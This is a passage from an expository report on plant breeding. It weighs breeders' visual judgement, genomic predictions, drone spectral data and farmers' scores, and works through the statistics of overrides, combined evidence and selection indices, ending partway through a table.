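The most experienced breeder discarded only one of the best new lines, but mainly because they kept 72% of the plots. The second breeder scored more harshly and kept 59 plots, which included no more of the best new lines than a random choice of 59 would have. All three breeders would have discarded the highest-yielding line, which they rated 5, 3 and 3. However, each yield came from a single plot, so that line may have yielded well because of its soil rather than its genes.

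The correlations measure how well a breeder can guess a plot's yield before harvest. Guessing a line's genetic merit is harder, because a plot's yield is only a rough measure of it. If plot yield predicts merit with an accuracy of about 0.57, as in the early German wheat trials, a rating that reflects merit only through the plot's yield would have an accuracy of 0.51 × 0.57, or about 0.29. This fits two older soybean studies that Bowman and colleagues cite, in which choosing single rows by eye was half as effective as weighing the harvest. A breeder could do better than 0.29 if she also noticed traits that last from season to season, such as disease resistance.

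Results varied considerably between trials. In North Carolina, one set of cotton lines gave a correlation of 0.11 at one location and 0.70 at another. Ratings in North Carolina in 2002 became more accurate as the day went on. In Louisiana, where the plants still had their leaves, none of the correlations was significant. Older work on other crops is just as mixed. In one study, two of three soybean breeders chose as well by eye as by weighed yield, but their material included crosses with unadapted lines, where differences may be easier to see. Visual selection for yield didn't work in oats. Fonseca (2020) cites poor results for grain yield but satisfactory ones for pest resistance and vigour in a forage grass.

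The cotton results support discarding obviously poor lines by eye, as long as the breeder keeps plenty of the rest, but not picking a few top lines by eye when the goal is yield.

### The wheat experiment

*Genomic assisted selection for enhancing line breeding* (Michel, Ametz and colleagues, 2016) describes the 2014 wheat trial, which the researchers ran with staff of the Austrian seed company Saatzucht Donau. In 2013, the researchers used a genomic model to select 60 lines, ten with the best predicted yields and 50 with the highest scores on an index of grain yield, protein yield and resistance to Fusarium head blight and stripe rust. The company's wheat breeder selected 70 lines using preliminary trial results and everything else known about the plants except genomic data. The researchers added 31 lines chosen at random and the five lowest on the index, then grew all the selected and added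 lines at several locations in 2014.

The breeder's lines and the lines from the genomic index both outyielded the random lines by 0.3 tonnes per hectare, or 3%. With only one season of results, the trial could easily have missed a modest difference between the two methods. If the lines' trial averages had a standard deviation of 0.5 tonnes per hectare, the 95% margin of error on the difference between groups of 60 and 70 lines would be about 0.17 tonnes, more than half of either method's gain.

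Equal yields also don't show which group contained the better varieties. The breeder had considered plant form, grain quality and disease resistance as well as yield, and the index gave a large weight to protein yield. Either group could have been better for a miller or for a farmer with a rust problem.

The same paper compared ways of ranking lines on paper. For each of four years, Michel and colleagues took 96 to 145 lines and correlated each ranking with the lines' results in the following year's multi-location trials:

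| Ranking based on | Grain yield | Protein content |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary trial result | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Preliminary trial result, adjusted using relatives in the same trial | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| GEBV from other years' trials | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| GEBV and adjusted trial result together | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| The same, using only markers whose effects agreed in both data sets | 0.48 | 0.63 |

The combined ranking was the best for both traits. If a breeder has 1,000 lines and keeps 200, a random choice would find 40 of the true best 200. By the paper's estimates, ranking by preliminary trial results would find about 60, and the best combined method would find about 90.

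Plot results alone did much worse than GEBVs in this table, yet the breeder, who had no GEBVs, matched the model in the field. The breeder may have learned more from the field than the yield figures showed, for instance by noticing disease, or selecting on the index may have given up some yield for protein. The table also somewhat understates the value of field data. Its lines had already passed a selection based partly on their plot results, which narrows the spread of those results and lowers their correlation with later yields. Most of the models that produced the GEBVs were also trained partly on later years' trials, which a breeder choosing lines at the time wouldn't have had.

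The field comparison didn't include the combined method or selection by a breeder who could see the GEBVs, which is how Saatzucht Donau later worked. The experiment therefore gives a reason to use both kinds of evidence, but it doesn't show how well a breeder uses them together.

### Genomic and field selection in other crops

Most other comparisons are between genomic predictions and measurements, and don't involve a breeder's judgement. *Development and Proof-of-Concept Application of Genome-Enabled Selection for Pea Grain Yield* used each method to select pea lines for severe drought, then grew the selected lines. Those selected on genomic predictions outyielded the average of their parents by 0.394 tonnes per hectare, and those selected on measured yield did so by 0.399. The gains were practically equal, so markers could have replaced the yield trials in that round of selection. But the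 model was trained on yields from the same two drought environments, and a new kind of drought would have been a harder test.

For a disease trait, selecting on markers worked better than selecting on one year's measurements. *Predicting Fusarium Head Blight Resistance for Advanced Trials* selected wheat lines for low levels of the toxin that the Fusarium fungus leaves in grain, and checked the choices against the following year's results. Selection was correct 82.4% of the time with a simple genomic model, 70.6% with a model using several traits, and 52.9% with the previous toxin measurements. Selecting on those measurements slightly raised the average toxin level. The percentages correspond to 14, 12 and 9 out of 17, so the difference may come from very few lines.

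Other studies report how often two methods pick the same lines. *Genomic selection for spot blotch in bread wheat breeding panels* selected the most resistant 10% of lines by GEBV and by disease scores. When the model came from a different panel of lines, the two methods agreed on 91.8% of the rejected lines and 25.7% of the selected ones. Two random selections of 10% would agree on 90% of the rejected lines and 10% of the selected ones, so the 25.7% is more informative than the 91.8%, which is close to chance.

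*GS4PB* describes a soybean trial in Minnesota in which genomic predictions and the previous year's field results each produced a list of 20 high-yielding lines and a list of 20 low-yielding ones. The two high lists shared seven lines and the two low lists shared 12. If the methods commonly agree more about bad lines than good ones, a programme could discard the lines that do badly on both and use its trial places for those on which the two methods disagree.

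*Beyond Predictive Ability*, a study of 1,941 oat lines by Tehseen, Brault and colleagues, compares the lines a breeder selected in 2018 with the 30% that had the highest predicted yields. About 30% of the breeder's lines would fall in the model's group by chance, and even a much larger overlap wouldn't show who chose better. The predictions came from cross-validation within the 2018 season, and an oat breeder also has to consider plant height and kernel plumpness. A more useful figure, which Tehseen and colleagues calculate for the model, is the average measured value of its top 30% minus the average of all the lines. The same figure for the breeder's selections, measured in a later season, would allow a direct comparison.

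### Models trained on one breeder's choices

The models discussed so far predict traits, but in two studies from 2025, Michel and colleagues trained models to predict which lines a breeder would keep. They used Saatzucht Donau's records, coding each wheat line as 1 if the breeder Franziska Löschenberger had kept it and 0 if she had discarded it, and tested whether a model trained on earlier cohorts could predict her choices in the next.

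The study from October 2025, by Michel, Löschenberger and colleagues, used an elastic net. This is a form of regression that shrinks the effects of all the predictors and drops the weakest. The predictors were 2,225 DNA markers, with or without the GEBVs for five traits. The model learned from three cohorts, gave each line in the following cohort a probability of being kept, and recommended the lines with the highest probabilities. The researchers scored it on precision:

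precision = recommended lines that the breeder had kept / all recommended lines

| Decision | Lines recommended | Precision, markers only | Precision, markers and GEBVs | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary to advanced trials | 50 of 400 | 16.4% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| Advanced to elite trials | 10 of 50 | About 22.6% | About 22.6% | 18.6% |
| Preliminary to elite trials | 10 of 400 | About 7% | About 7% | 1.8% |

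At the first stage, Löschenberger had kept about nine of the 50 lines the model recommended, compared with about six expected from a random choice. In the last row, the model had to pick the lines that would survive both stages, using only what was known at the start. Its precision was about four times that of a random choice, but its ten recommended lines included, on average, fewer than one that she kept through both stages. Michel and colleagues describe the model as unreliable for predicting which lines will get that far.

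In the earlier study, from May 2025, Michel and colleagues tested four kinds of model on the first decision alone. They trained the models on two cohorts and had them recommend ten of the 80 lines in the next cohort. Precision was 16 to 18% with markers as predictors, and three of the four models reached 20 to 22% with GEBVs. The best model's precision rose to 32% when its training data also included some of the breeder's decisions on the current cohort. The improvement remained when they kept the size of the training population the same, so a larger population wasn't the main reason for it.

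That result led to the feedback loop described earlier, in which the model recommends 60 of 480 lines and learns from the breeder's answers. In each later round, it recommends only enough lines to fill the remaining places, until she has chosen 60. By the fifth round of the simulation on Löschenberger's past decisions, the models had usually found more than 60% of the lines she had actually chosen, compared with less than 50% for random suggestions.

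The model would have saved the breeder a modest amount of work. To find 90% of the lines she wanted, she would have had to judge 70% of the cohort (about 336 lines) with the model's help and 86% (about 413) with random suggestions. At two minutes a line, she would save around two and a half hours, but she would still not have seen about six of the lines she wanted.

A live version could also behave differently because its recommendations can influence breeders' decisions, whereas old decisions are already fixed. A breeder may accept a line she would otherwise have rejected because the model recommends it. Her acceptance then counts as new evidence for the recommendation, and the model recommends similar lines in the next round. Her choices and the model's recommendations could agree more and more closely without either getting better.

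### What agreement with the breeder can show

Low precision doesn't prove that the model chose badly. Suppose the breeder's accuracy is 0.5 and she keeps a tenth of the lines. Only about 32% of her choices then belong to the true top tenth, so a model that recommended exactly the true top tenth would have a precision of about 32%. Michel and colleagues call breeders' decisions the gold standard but acknowledge that breeders advance some lines that later fail to meet registration requirements.

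High precision wouldn't prove that the model chose well, either, because Löschenberger had already used the GEBVs to make her choices. A model that predicts those choices from the same GEBVs is partly detecting her use of them. This helps explain why adding the GEBVs raised precision, and it means the increase is only weak evidence that the GEBVs were right.

The October study makes a stronger claim, that many of the lines the model recommended and the breeder had discarded look promising in retrospect. Its evidence is the lines' GEBVs. Compared with Löschenberger, the model selected lines with somewhat lower predicted yield and slightly more protein, and it selected more strongly against Fusarium. But a model that takes GEBVs as inputs is likely to recommend lines with good GEBVs, whether or not they do well in a field. Löschenberger may have discarded some of those lines for faults that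 GEBVs don't measure. To find out, the company would have to grow the lines that only the model recommended beside the lines that only the breeder kept, as the 2014 trial did.

A model trained on past decisions can also learn the mistakes in them. De Freitas and colleagues warn that panels in product development form unspoken ideas of what looks promising, and that a model trained on their decisions applies those ideas on a larger scale. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) describes a related problem in hiring software. Records of whom recruiters clicked on or contacted mix together whom they happened to see, whom they liked and who could do the job. Similarly, a breeder's records may give the model the same zero for a line she discarded because it was poor, one she discarded because she had enough lines from that family, and one she walked past at the end of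 a long day.

The wheat data show signs of this. Markers explained 53 to 77% of the variation in Löschenberger's decisions within single cohorts, but only 45% across all five together. Michel and colleagues suggest that the weather in a particular year may have affected her impressions of the plants. If so, a model that keeps learning from the current cohort will get better at predicting her choices partly by learning that season's impressions, which may not apply to the next season.

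De Freitas and colleagues recommend training on what happened to products after launch instead of on the panel's decisions. The equivalent for wheat is to train on later trial results, as ordinary genomic selection does. Even if a breeder's past choices weren't the best ones, a model of them can still show her how she has been trading protein against yield, or give a new breeder a rough idea of what a predecessor looked for.

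### Overrides in other fields

Better evidence on overrides comes from hiring. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers saw the test's recommendation and could ignore it. Among managers with similar applicant pools, those who more often overruled the test made worse hires, judged mainly by how long people stayed in the job. Like breeders, the managers had information of their own, because they had met the applicants, but on average it didn't make up for their mistakes.

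The finding is about managers' habits, so it doesn't mean that every exception was wrong. It also depends on the outcome measured. A breeder who overrules a yield model to avoid rust will look bad if she is judged only on yield in a year without rust.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, with losses more in decision tasks than in creative ones. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, which also draws on a 2025 paper by Rieger and colleagues, describes the same pattern in baggage screening, face matching and the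 detection of fake reviews. It suggests that people feel they ought to contribute something, underestimate how good the system is, and trust human judgement more.

In many of these tasks, the person and the AI judge the same image or text, so the person has little to add. A breeder who has walked the plots can add more, so the pooled results are most relevant to lines she knows only from the spreadsheet.

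Dell'Acqua's recruiters show how overrides can be fairly perceptive and still do harm. With a tool that was right 85% of the time, they followed its advice on 74% of applicants and made the correct decision on 74%. If every override simply turned a yes into a no or the reverse, then:

0.74 = 0.85 − 0.26a + 0.26(1 − a)

Here 0.26 is the share of recommendations the recruiters overruled, and a is the fraction of those that had been right. Solving gives a ≈ 0.71. Overruling at random would have given 0.85, so the recruiters had some idea of where the tool went wrong. They corrected about half of its errors, but they also reversed more than twice as many good recommendations as bad ones. With a yes-or-no decision, overrides help only if the tool is wrong in more than half of the cases people overrule.

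### When an override is worth making

A breeder with a fixed number of trial places can't add a line without removing another, so each of her overrides is a swap. Suppose the model ranks line A above line B, and the difference between their GEBVs is d. The breeder knows something about the two lines that the model doesn't, and thinks it is worth h in B's favour. Her estimates of this kind are sometimes too generous. Let k be the fraction of such claimed advantages that has turned out to be real, on average, in later trials. Then:

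expected gain from the swap = k × h − d

The swap is worth making when h is larger than d/k. The cohort of 400 lines used earlier, with an accuracy of 0.5 and a genetic standard deviation of 0.4 tonnes per hectare, gives these figures:

| Swap | Difference in GEBV (t/ha) | Advantage she must see if k = 0.5 (t/ha) | If k = 0.25 (t/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41st line replaces 40th | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
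| 100th line replaces 40th | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 200th line replaces 40th | 0.26 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 41st line replaces 1st | 0.34 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

The model's predictions for lines near the selection cutoff are almost equal, so any real information the breeder has should decide between them. She needs a much stronger reason to select the line ranked 200th. If only a quarter of the advantage she claims for a line usually holds up, she would have to see an advantage of one tonne per hectare, or two and a half genetic standard deviations, and she should probably question her own assessment before acting on it.

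Faults work a little differently, because a serious one can make a line worthless however well it yields. Let V be the chance that the line belongs to the true top tenth if it is sound, and W the same chance for the line that would replace it. If p is the probability that the fault is real and would rule the line out, the breeder should drop the line when:

(1 − p) × V < W, or p > 1 − W/V

In the same cohort, the top-ranked line has about a 59% chance of belonging to the true top tenth, and the 41st line, which would replace it, has about 23%. The breeder should drop the top line only if she is more than 61% sure of the fault. For the 40th line, a fault probability of about 1% is enough to justify dropping it, because the 41st is almost as good. If she suspects that the top line is susceptible to rust, she can keep it and test it in a disease nursery, which is a small expense compared with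 losing the line.

Both calculations assume that the breeder's information is new. If she marks a line down because its parent was prone to Fusarium, and the Fusarium GEBV already reflects the parent's record, she counts the same evidence twice. Infected ears on the line itself are new evidence, unless the model already includes them.

The value of k will also differ between traits. The sheep classers would probably have a high k for feet and legs and a low one for worm resistance, and the cotton breeders' k for yield evidently changed from one field to the next. Few breeders can know their k unless they record their overrides and later trial both lines in each swap.

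Some of what a breeder knows applies to the whole list. If millers start paying more for protein, she could promote high-protein lines one at a time, but she would probably miss the ones she doesn't remember. She could instead apply what she knows to every line by raising the weight on protein and ranking all 400 again.

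## Combining genomic, field and other evidence

A breeder who re-ranks 400 lines has to combine the evidence about each trait, such as a GEBV for yield and the yield of one plot, and decide how much each trait should count in the total.

### What each kind of evidence adds

| Input | What it adds | Where it errs |
|---|---|---|
| GEBV | Results from relatives' trials, before anyone sows the line | Weak for unusual lines and new conditions; repeats errors in the old trials |
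| Plot trial | The line's own performance | One season's weather and one patch of soil |
| Drone or spectral data | Measurements of the growing crop or the grain | Reflects soil and water as well as genes |
| Disease nursery | Resistance under deliberate infection | One year's weather and strains |
| Crop model | Expected response to conditions the line hasn't met | Needs weather and soil data that may be missing or wrong |
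| Visual score | Faults and overall form | Varies between people and days |
| Farmers' preferences | Whether growers would want the line | Varies between places and groups of farmers |

GEBVs depend heavily on the quality of the trials behind them. *Phenotyping replication strongly influences genomic predictive ability in sweet sorghum* (Charles, Rice and colleagues, 2026) showed that the number of replicate plots made a large difference to the predictions in three field environments in Haiti.

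Disease nurseries can give precise results within a single year that are less consistent across years. In *Genomic and hyperspectral imaging-based prediction blending enables selection for reduced deoxynivalenol content*, Concepcion, Noble and colleagues (2025) infected wheat with Fusarium at Michigan State University and measured the toxin in the grain. Heritability was 0.85 in 2021 and 0.81 in 2022, but only 0.55 across the two years. The two-year figure is rough because only 37 of the 558 lines were grown in both years.

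Crop growth models simulate a crop's performance from its genetics, environment and management, as Negus, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *The role of artificial intelligence in crop improvement*. To use one for next season, a breeder has to supply past, typical or forecast weather. According to *Integrating Envirotyping and Phenomics for AI-Enabled Multi-Environment Genomic Prediction in Crop Breeding*, environmental data help most when they match the crop's stages of development. For instance, a measure of heat during flowering is likely to be more useful than the season's average temperature, and raw weather tables may only add noise.

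Software can make some visual scores more consistent. The Alliance of Bioversity and CIAT's *How inclusive design is shifting power to farmers* describes phone tools that count plants and pods and rate disease from photographs. The organisation itself reports that the tools' results correlate with reference measurements at 0.88 to 0.95. The tools don't replace a breeder's general impression of a line, because each measures only the trait its developers trained it on.

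### When a second input helps

Suppose a breeder has two inputs for the same trait and gives each the best possible weight. The accuracy of the pair, R, is then:

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2·r₁·r₂·c) / (1 − c²)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the accuracies of the two inputs, and c is the correlation between them across the candidates.

If a GEBV has an accuracy of 0.5 and a field result has an accuracy of 0.6, the two will correlate somewhat even when their errors are unrelated, because both partly reflect true merit. Their correlation, c, is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The formula gives R² = (0.25 + 0.36 − 0.18) / 0.91 = 0.47, so R is about 0.69. If c is 0.7 instead, R² = (0.25 + 0.36 − 0.42) / 0.51 = 0.37, and R is about 0.61.

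| Correlation between the inputs | Accuracy of the pair | True top-tenth lines among 40 chosen from 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Field result alone | 0.60 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 17 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 16 |
| 0.83 | 0.60 | 16 |

When the GEBV and the field result correlate at 0.83, the GEBV adds nothing to the field result, although its own accuracy is still 0.5. A breeder choosing what information to pay for next should therefore consider how much it would add to what is already known, as well as how accurate it is. In the 2016 wheat experiment, GEBVs correlated with later yields at 0.39, plot results at 0.33, and the two combined at 0.46. The formula gives this combined figure if GEBVs and plot results correlated with each other at only about 0.24.

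The best weights also depend on c, the correlation between the GEBV and the field result. The field result should count about 1.4 times as much as the GEBV when c is 0.3, and about three times as much when c is 0.7. Few teams know the figures needed to set these weights well, so they may simply put the two on the same scale and average them. If the errors are unrelated, this lowers accuracy only from 0.69 to 0.68. When c is 0.7, the plain average is very slightly less accurate than the field result alone.

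Teams can calculate c from two columns of a spreadsheet, without waiting for later trials. If c is much higher than the product of the two accuracies, the inputs probably share errors.

### Evidence counted twice

Models trained on the same trials often share errors. Genomic models learn from trial records, as Crossa, Martini and colleagues (2025) explain in *Expanding genomic prediction in plant breeding*, so they can also learn the errors in those records. If one family happened to grow on a fertile strip, GBLUP and a neural network will both tend to rate it too highly. Their agreement doesn't give a breeder independent evidence for the family, because both models learned from the same plots. Averaging models can still help, as it did for the winning team in the maize competition, because each method also makes errors of its own, but it can't correct for the fertile strip.

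Double counting is more direct when a GEBV already includes the line's own field result. Suppose a line has no relatives in the trials and yielded 1.0 tonne per hectare above average in one plot. With a heritability of one third, its GEBV is 0.33 tonnes. If the breeder then moves the line up because it "also did well in the field", she may be counting that plot twice and treating the line as if its GEBV were 0.67 tonnes.

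The formula can show the effect of counting a plot twice across a whole cohort. Suppose the relatives' results alone give an accuracy of 0.5 and a single plot gives 0.58, with unrelated errors. A GEBV that uses both has an accuracy of 0.67. If the breeder then combines this GEBV with the same plot, as though the plot were new evidence, she will calculate an accuracy of 0.76. The real accuracy will be about 0.66, slightly lower than that of the GEBV alone. The ranking is only slightly less accurate, but she will be much too confident in it and may give a line fewer trials than it needs.

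To avoid this, the analyst can put all the results into one model and tell the breeder which trials it includes. Or the analyst can leave the current season's plot results out of the GEBV, and the breeder can combine the two herself. Either method works if everyone knows which one the team is using.

### Spectral data and markers in wheat

Drone images can appear far better than markers at predicting yield. For *Optimizing biomass partitioning in wheat using UAV-based hyperspectral phenomic and genomic prediction*, Kunwar, Babar and colleagues (2026) grew 341 wheat lines at one site in Florida between 2022 and 2024, though not every line every year. About a week after flowering, they flew a drone over the plots with a hyperspectral camera that measured reflected light in 273 narrow bands. Their spectral model worked like GBLUP, but calculated the similarity between lines from their reflected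 light instead of their markers. A third model combined markers, spectra, simpler image measurements and weather.

These are the results for grain yield:

| Test | Markers | Spectra | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive ability, data split at random | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Predictive ability, one year left out of training | 0.41 at best | 0.32 to 0.66 | Similar to spectra |
| Predictive ability, 120 new breeding lines | −0.01 | 0.61 | Similar to spectra |
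| Share of the 30 highest-yielding new lines found | 20% | 40% | 47% |

Choosing 30 of the 120 new lines at random would find 7 or 8 of the best 30 on average. The marker model did no better than chance, while the combined model found 14 and the spectral model 12. Markers predicted harvest index, the share of the plant's weight that is grain, better than spectra did, but their predictive ability in the new lines was only 0.17, compared with −0.01 for spectra.

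The spectral results come from images of the same plots that the researchers later harvested, so they are not forecasts of a future season. The images could show a dry corner or a thin stand that lowered a plot's yield. Even in the test that left a year out, the model still received that year's images. The 120 new lines also grew at the same site as the training lines, in a season that the training data covered. Kunwar and colleagues acknowledge that same-season data limit the method's use for forward prediction and that spectra pick up differences that aren't genetic. They suggest using markers to choose parents before sowing and images to screen lines during the season.

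A standard formula, which *Evaluation of mid-infrared milk spectroscopy as a tool for genetic improvement* applies to dairy cows, separates the two sources of agreement:

observed correlation = r_g·h₁·h₂ + r_e·√(1 − h₁²)·√(1 − h₂²)

The subscripts stand for the image prediction and the plot yield. h² is heritability, r_g is the correlation between the genetic parts of the two, and r_e is the correlation between their remaining parts, which include the effects of soil. Suppose the image prediction has a heritability of 0.5 and the plot yield one third. An observed correlation of about 0.63 could come from a genetic correlation of 0.9 and a non-genetic one of 0.45, or from 0.4 and 0.8. The accuracy of the images as a guide to genetic merit in yield would be 0.64 in the first case and 0.28 in the second, and a breeder who saw only the 0.63 couldn't tell which case applied. To find out, she could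 use this year's images to predict the same lines' yields next year at other sites.

Concepcion and colleagues did test their models on later material, though here too the images came from the candidates' own season. They photographed infected wheat grains with a hyperspectral camera to see whether images could replace slow laboratory tests for the toxin. In cross-validation on the 2021 trial, spectra reached a predictive ability of 0.82. The researchers then predicted the toxin in new breeding lines, averaging the predictions from eight kinds of model:

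| Training year | Year of the new lines | Spectra | Markers | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2022 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 2021 | 2023 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 2022 | 2022 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| 2022 | 2023 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Both | 2022 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Both | 2023 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.31 |

The models trained in 2021 were the best in cross-validation and the worst on new lines. One likely reason is that red light was the most informative in 2021 and blue light in 2022, so a model that had learned one year's pattern was of little use in another. Combining spectra with markers did not solve this problem. In one test, spectra scored 0.52 and markers 0.14, but their average scored only 0.41 because it gave the much weaker input equal weight. The average may still have been the better guide for choosing parents, because its estimated genetic correlation with the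 toxin was slightly higher than that of spectra alone (0.50 compared with 0.47).

Spectra can also measure the wrong trait. Dallinger, Löschenberger and colleagues (2023), in *Predictor bias in genomic and phenomic selection*, found that near-infrared measurements of wheat grain gave inflated predictive ability for yield and that the predictions were biased towards protein content. A breeder who adds a separate score for protein would then count protein twice.

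### Gains and failures in other crops

A second trait tends to help most when breeders have measured it on the candidates themselves. *Genomic selection shows improved expected genetic gain over phenotypic selection* predicted spring yield in white clover using two other traits. The predictions improved only when the candidates, as well as the training plants, had records for these traits. Predictive ability then rose by 28% with a trait that correlated with yield at 0.35, and by 124% with one that correlated at 0.73. Using both traits was no better than using the more strongly correlated one alone. As with the drone images, shared growing conditions may explain some of the gain.

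In field peas, adding disease scores raised the accuracy of yield predictions from 0.56 to as much as 0.60. But *Genomic prediction for grain yield and biotic stress resistance in field pea* recommends the simpler yield model for forward prediction, since breeders may have no disease scores for young lines.

Adding weak or unrelated inputs to a prediction improves it little. In *Heritability of behavioral traits and their genetic correlations with carcass traits*, behaviour records for beef cattle did not improve predictions of carcass quality. In *Evaluation of genomic and phenomic prediction for application in apple breeding*, the best marker model had an average predictive ability of 0.56, and the best spectral model 0.21. The best combined model scored 0.003 lower than markers alone. Even if the errors had been unrelated, adding an input as weak as the spectral data could have raised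 predictive ability only to about 0.58.

Two cameras over the same field can also be redundant. *Temporal phenomic predictions from unoccupied aerial systems can outperform genomic predictions* tested an ordinary colour camera and a multispectral one on 118 maize hybrids. For new hybrids in environments the model had been trained on, multispectral images scored 0.80, colour images 0.72 and markers 0.71. In new environments the order reversed, with markers at 0.55, colour images at 0.53 and multispectral images at 0.47. Combining data from the two cameras did not improve predictions.

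It is unclear how much combining data helped in one trial of 2,994 winter wheat lines at two sites over two years. The discussion in *Phenomic and genomic prediction of yield on multiple locations in winter wheat* concludes that a few image and field measurements predicted yield at least as well as markers or the combined data. However, the study's abstract and the review of environmental and image data both report a gain from combining them. According to the same review, small gains in familiar environments can disappear in unfamiliar ones, so a programme should test a combination on the kind of prediction it needs before paying for the extra data every year.

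### Ethiopian farmers' scores

Farmers may notice things in a plot that yield doesn't measure. Gesesse, Nigir and colleagues (2023), in *Genomics-driven breeding for local adaptation of durum wheat*, asked Ethiopian wheat growers to walk through trials near flowering time and rate how much they liked each plot from 1 to 5. Men and women scored separately, and the study covered 10,400 plots at three sites. The scores had a heritability of 0.45, close to the 0.49 for yield, so farmers were responding to repeatable differences between lines.

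The researchers trained genomic models on an older collection of 400 varieties, mostly traditional ones, and predicted the yields of 1,200 new lines bred partly from them. The model trained on measured yield had no positive predictive ability, while the one trained on farmers' scores reached 0.09. When the researchers instead trained models on the new lines and predicted yields in the old collection, predictive ability was 0.11 using farmers' scores and 0.02 using measured yield.

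Gesesse and colleagues call it striking that farmers' opinions predicted yield better than yield measurements did. They suggest that farmers judge by traits more heritable than yield, or draw on many seasons of experience. But a correlation of 0.09 is very low. Allowing for errors in the yield data, a breeder who used these predictions to select the top tenth would find about 14% of the true top tenth, compared with 10% by chance. At Kulumsa, a high-yielding site unlike those where the older collection grew, the predictions were negatively correlated with yield.

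Farmers' scores are better evidence of what farmers will want to grow than of yield. At Geregera, where drought often comes late in the season, farmers preferred early-maturing lines and didn't put yield first. At Kulumsa, they favoured high yield. A breeder could learn from this to weight traits differently for the two places, even if she didn't use the scores to predict yield.

In an earlier study, *Data-driven decentralized breeding increases prediction accuracy in a challenging crop production environment* (2021), de Sousa, van Etten and colleagues ran the trials on farms. They sent small sets of seed to 1,165 Ethiopian farmers, who each grew three of 41 selected wheats plus a commercial variety, and the researchers ranked the results. They compared a genomic model trained on research-station data with one trained on the farm results, using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right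 order minus the share in the wrong order. For farmers' overall opinion, τ was 0.14 with station data and 0.25 with farm data, so the models put about 57% and 63% of pairs in the right order. For yield, τ was 0.05 and 0.11, or about 52% and 55% of pairs.

Farm data therefore helped, but neither model could predict yield well on a particular farm, and the two did about equally well for yield in the season with the most farms. The models also used different statistical methods, so trial location may not explain the whole difference. Breeders have mostly used on-farm trials at the last stage, when few lines remain. *The tricot approach*, a review of this kind of farmer-run trial, suggests that breeders could start these trials earlier if each farm grew a few lines and a genomic model connected the results.

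### Weighing one trait against another

A selection index for GEBVs is the weighted sum:

I = w₁·GEBV₁ + w₂·GEBV₂ + w₃·GEBV₃ + …

The most direct way to set each weight, w, is to estimate the value of one more unit of the trait. Suppose an extra tonne of wheat brings a farmer £180, and an extra percentage point of protein brings £80 per hectare. A line with a GEBV of +0.3 tonnes for yield and −0.5 points for protein is worth 0.3 × 180 − 0.5 × 80, or £14 per hectare more than average. If the protein premium doubles, the same line is worth £26 per hectare less than average.

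Raw measurements need a further adjustment because some are much noisier than others. The Smith–Hazel index makes this adjustment by giving the measurements the weights b = P⁻¹Gw, where w is the vector of economic values and P and G are the covariance matrices of the measurements and the genetic merits. If the traits are uncorrelated, each weight is the trait's economic value multiplied by its heritability. GEBVs have already been shrunk to account for noise, so a breeder can usually apply economic values to them directly.

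Some benefits have no clear price. For these, the breeder can use a desired-gains index, in which she states how much she wants each trait to improve and the analyst calculates the weights from those targets. Breeders can also choose weights by judgement, perhaps after asking farmers. The Alliance of Bioversity and CIAT describes a pilot in which software transcribed farmers' spoken comments in Swahili and ranked the traits they mentioned, so that breeders could use the rankings in an index.

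The choice of weights can completely reorder a list. These three invented lines have GEBVs in genetic standard deviations, with higher values better for every trait:

| | Line A | Line B | Line C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | +1.5 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Protein | −1.0 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| Fusarium resistance | −0.2 | +0.3 | +1.8 |
| **Index with weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1** | **0.83 (1st)** | 0.59 (2nd) | 0.28 (3rd) |
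| **Index with weights 0.4, 0.5, 0.1** | 0.08 (3rd) | **0.62 (1st)** | 0.16 (2nd) |
| **Index with weights 0.4, 0.1, 0.5** | 0.40 (3rd) | 0.46 (2nd) | **0.96 (1st)** |

The predictions are the same in every row, so more accurate GEBVs wouldn't determine which order is right. The right order depends on the market and on how often Fusarium occurs.

An index also selects for the goal in its formula, which may not be the breeder's. Fritsche-Neto, Queiroz and colleagues (2026), in *Combining genomic prediction and multi-trait indices through stochastic simulations*, simulated 30 years of rice breeding. The aims were to raise yield, reduce chalky grain and keep plant height about the same, and all the indices used the numbers 0.70, −0.15 and 0.15 for these traits. The simplest index favoured plants near a target height, but the Smith–Hazel index gave height itself a positive weight and so favoured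 taller plants. With genomic selection, the Smith–Hazel index raised height by about six to seven of the starting population's genetic standard deviations, roughly twice as much as the simplest index did without genomic selection.

When the simulated breeders calculated the index first and then predicted it as a single trait, the predictions soon had almost no accuracy for chalkiness. Predicting each trait separately and then combining the GEBVs reduced chalkiness more, with no significant loss of yield. Separate predictions also let the breeder see why a line ranks where it does.

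### Thresholds and individual judgement

Many plant breeders set a minimum for each trait and discard any line that falls short. *Optimum breeding strategies using genomic and phenotypic selection* explains that they rarely have data on every trait at once. Some tests are also too expensive to run on thousands of lines, so a breeder can screen for height in the field and save the baking tests for the lines that remain. Genomic selection weakens this reason for discarding lines one trait at a time, because one DNA sample gives GEBVs for all the traits in the model.

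Batista, Gaynor and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term comparison between index selection and optimal independent culling in plant breeding*, simulated both methods for 20 cycles, with two traits that tended to work against each other. Thresholds produced almost the same gain as an index if the computer recalculated the best threshold every cycle. A simpler rule, keeping the best 10% on one trait and then the best 10% of those on the other, did much worse:

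| Importance of the second trait relative to the first | Best share to keep on the first trait | Extra gain from the index, per unit of diversity lost, over the 10% rule |
|---|---|---|
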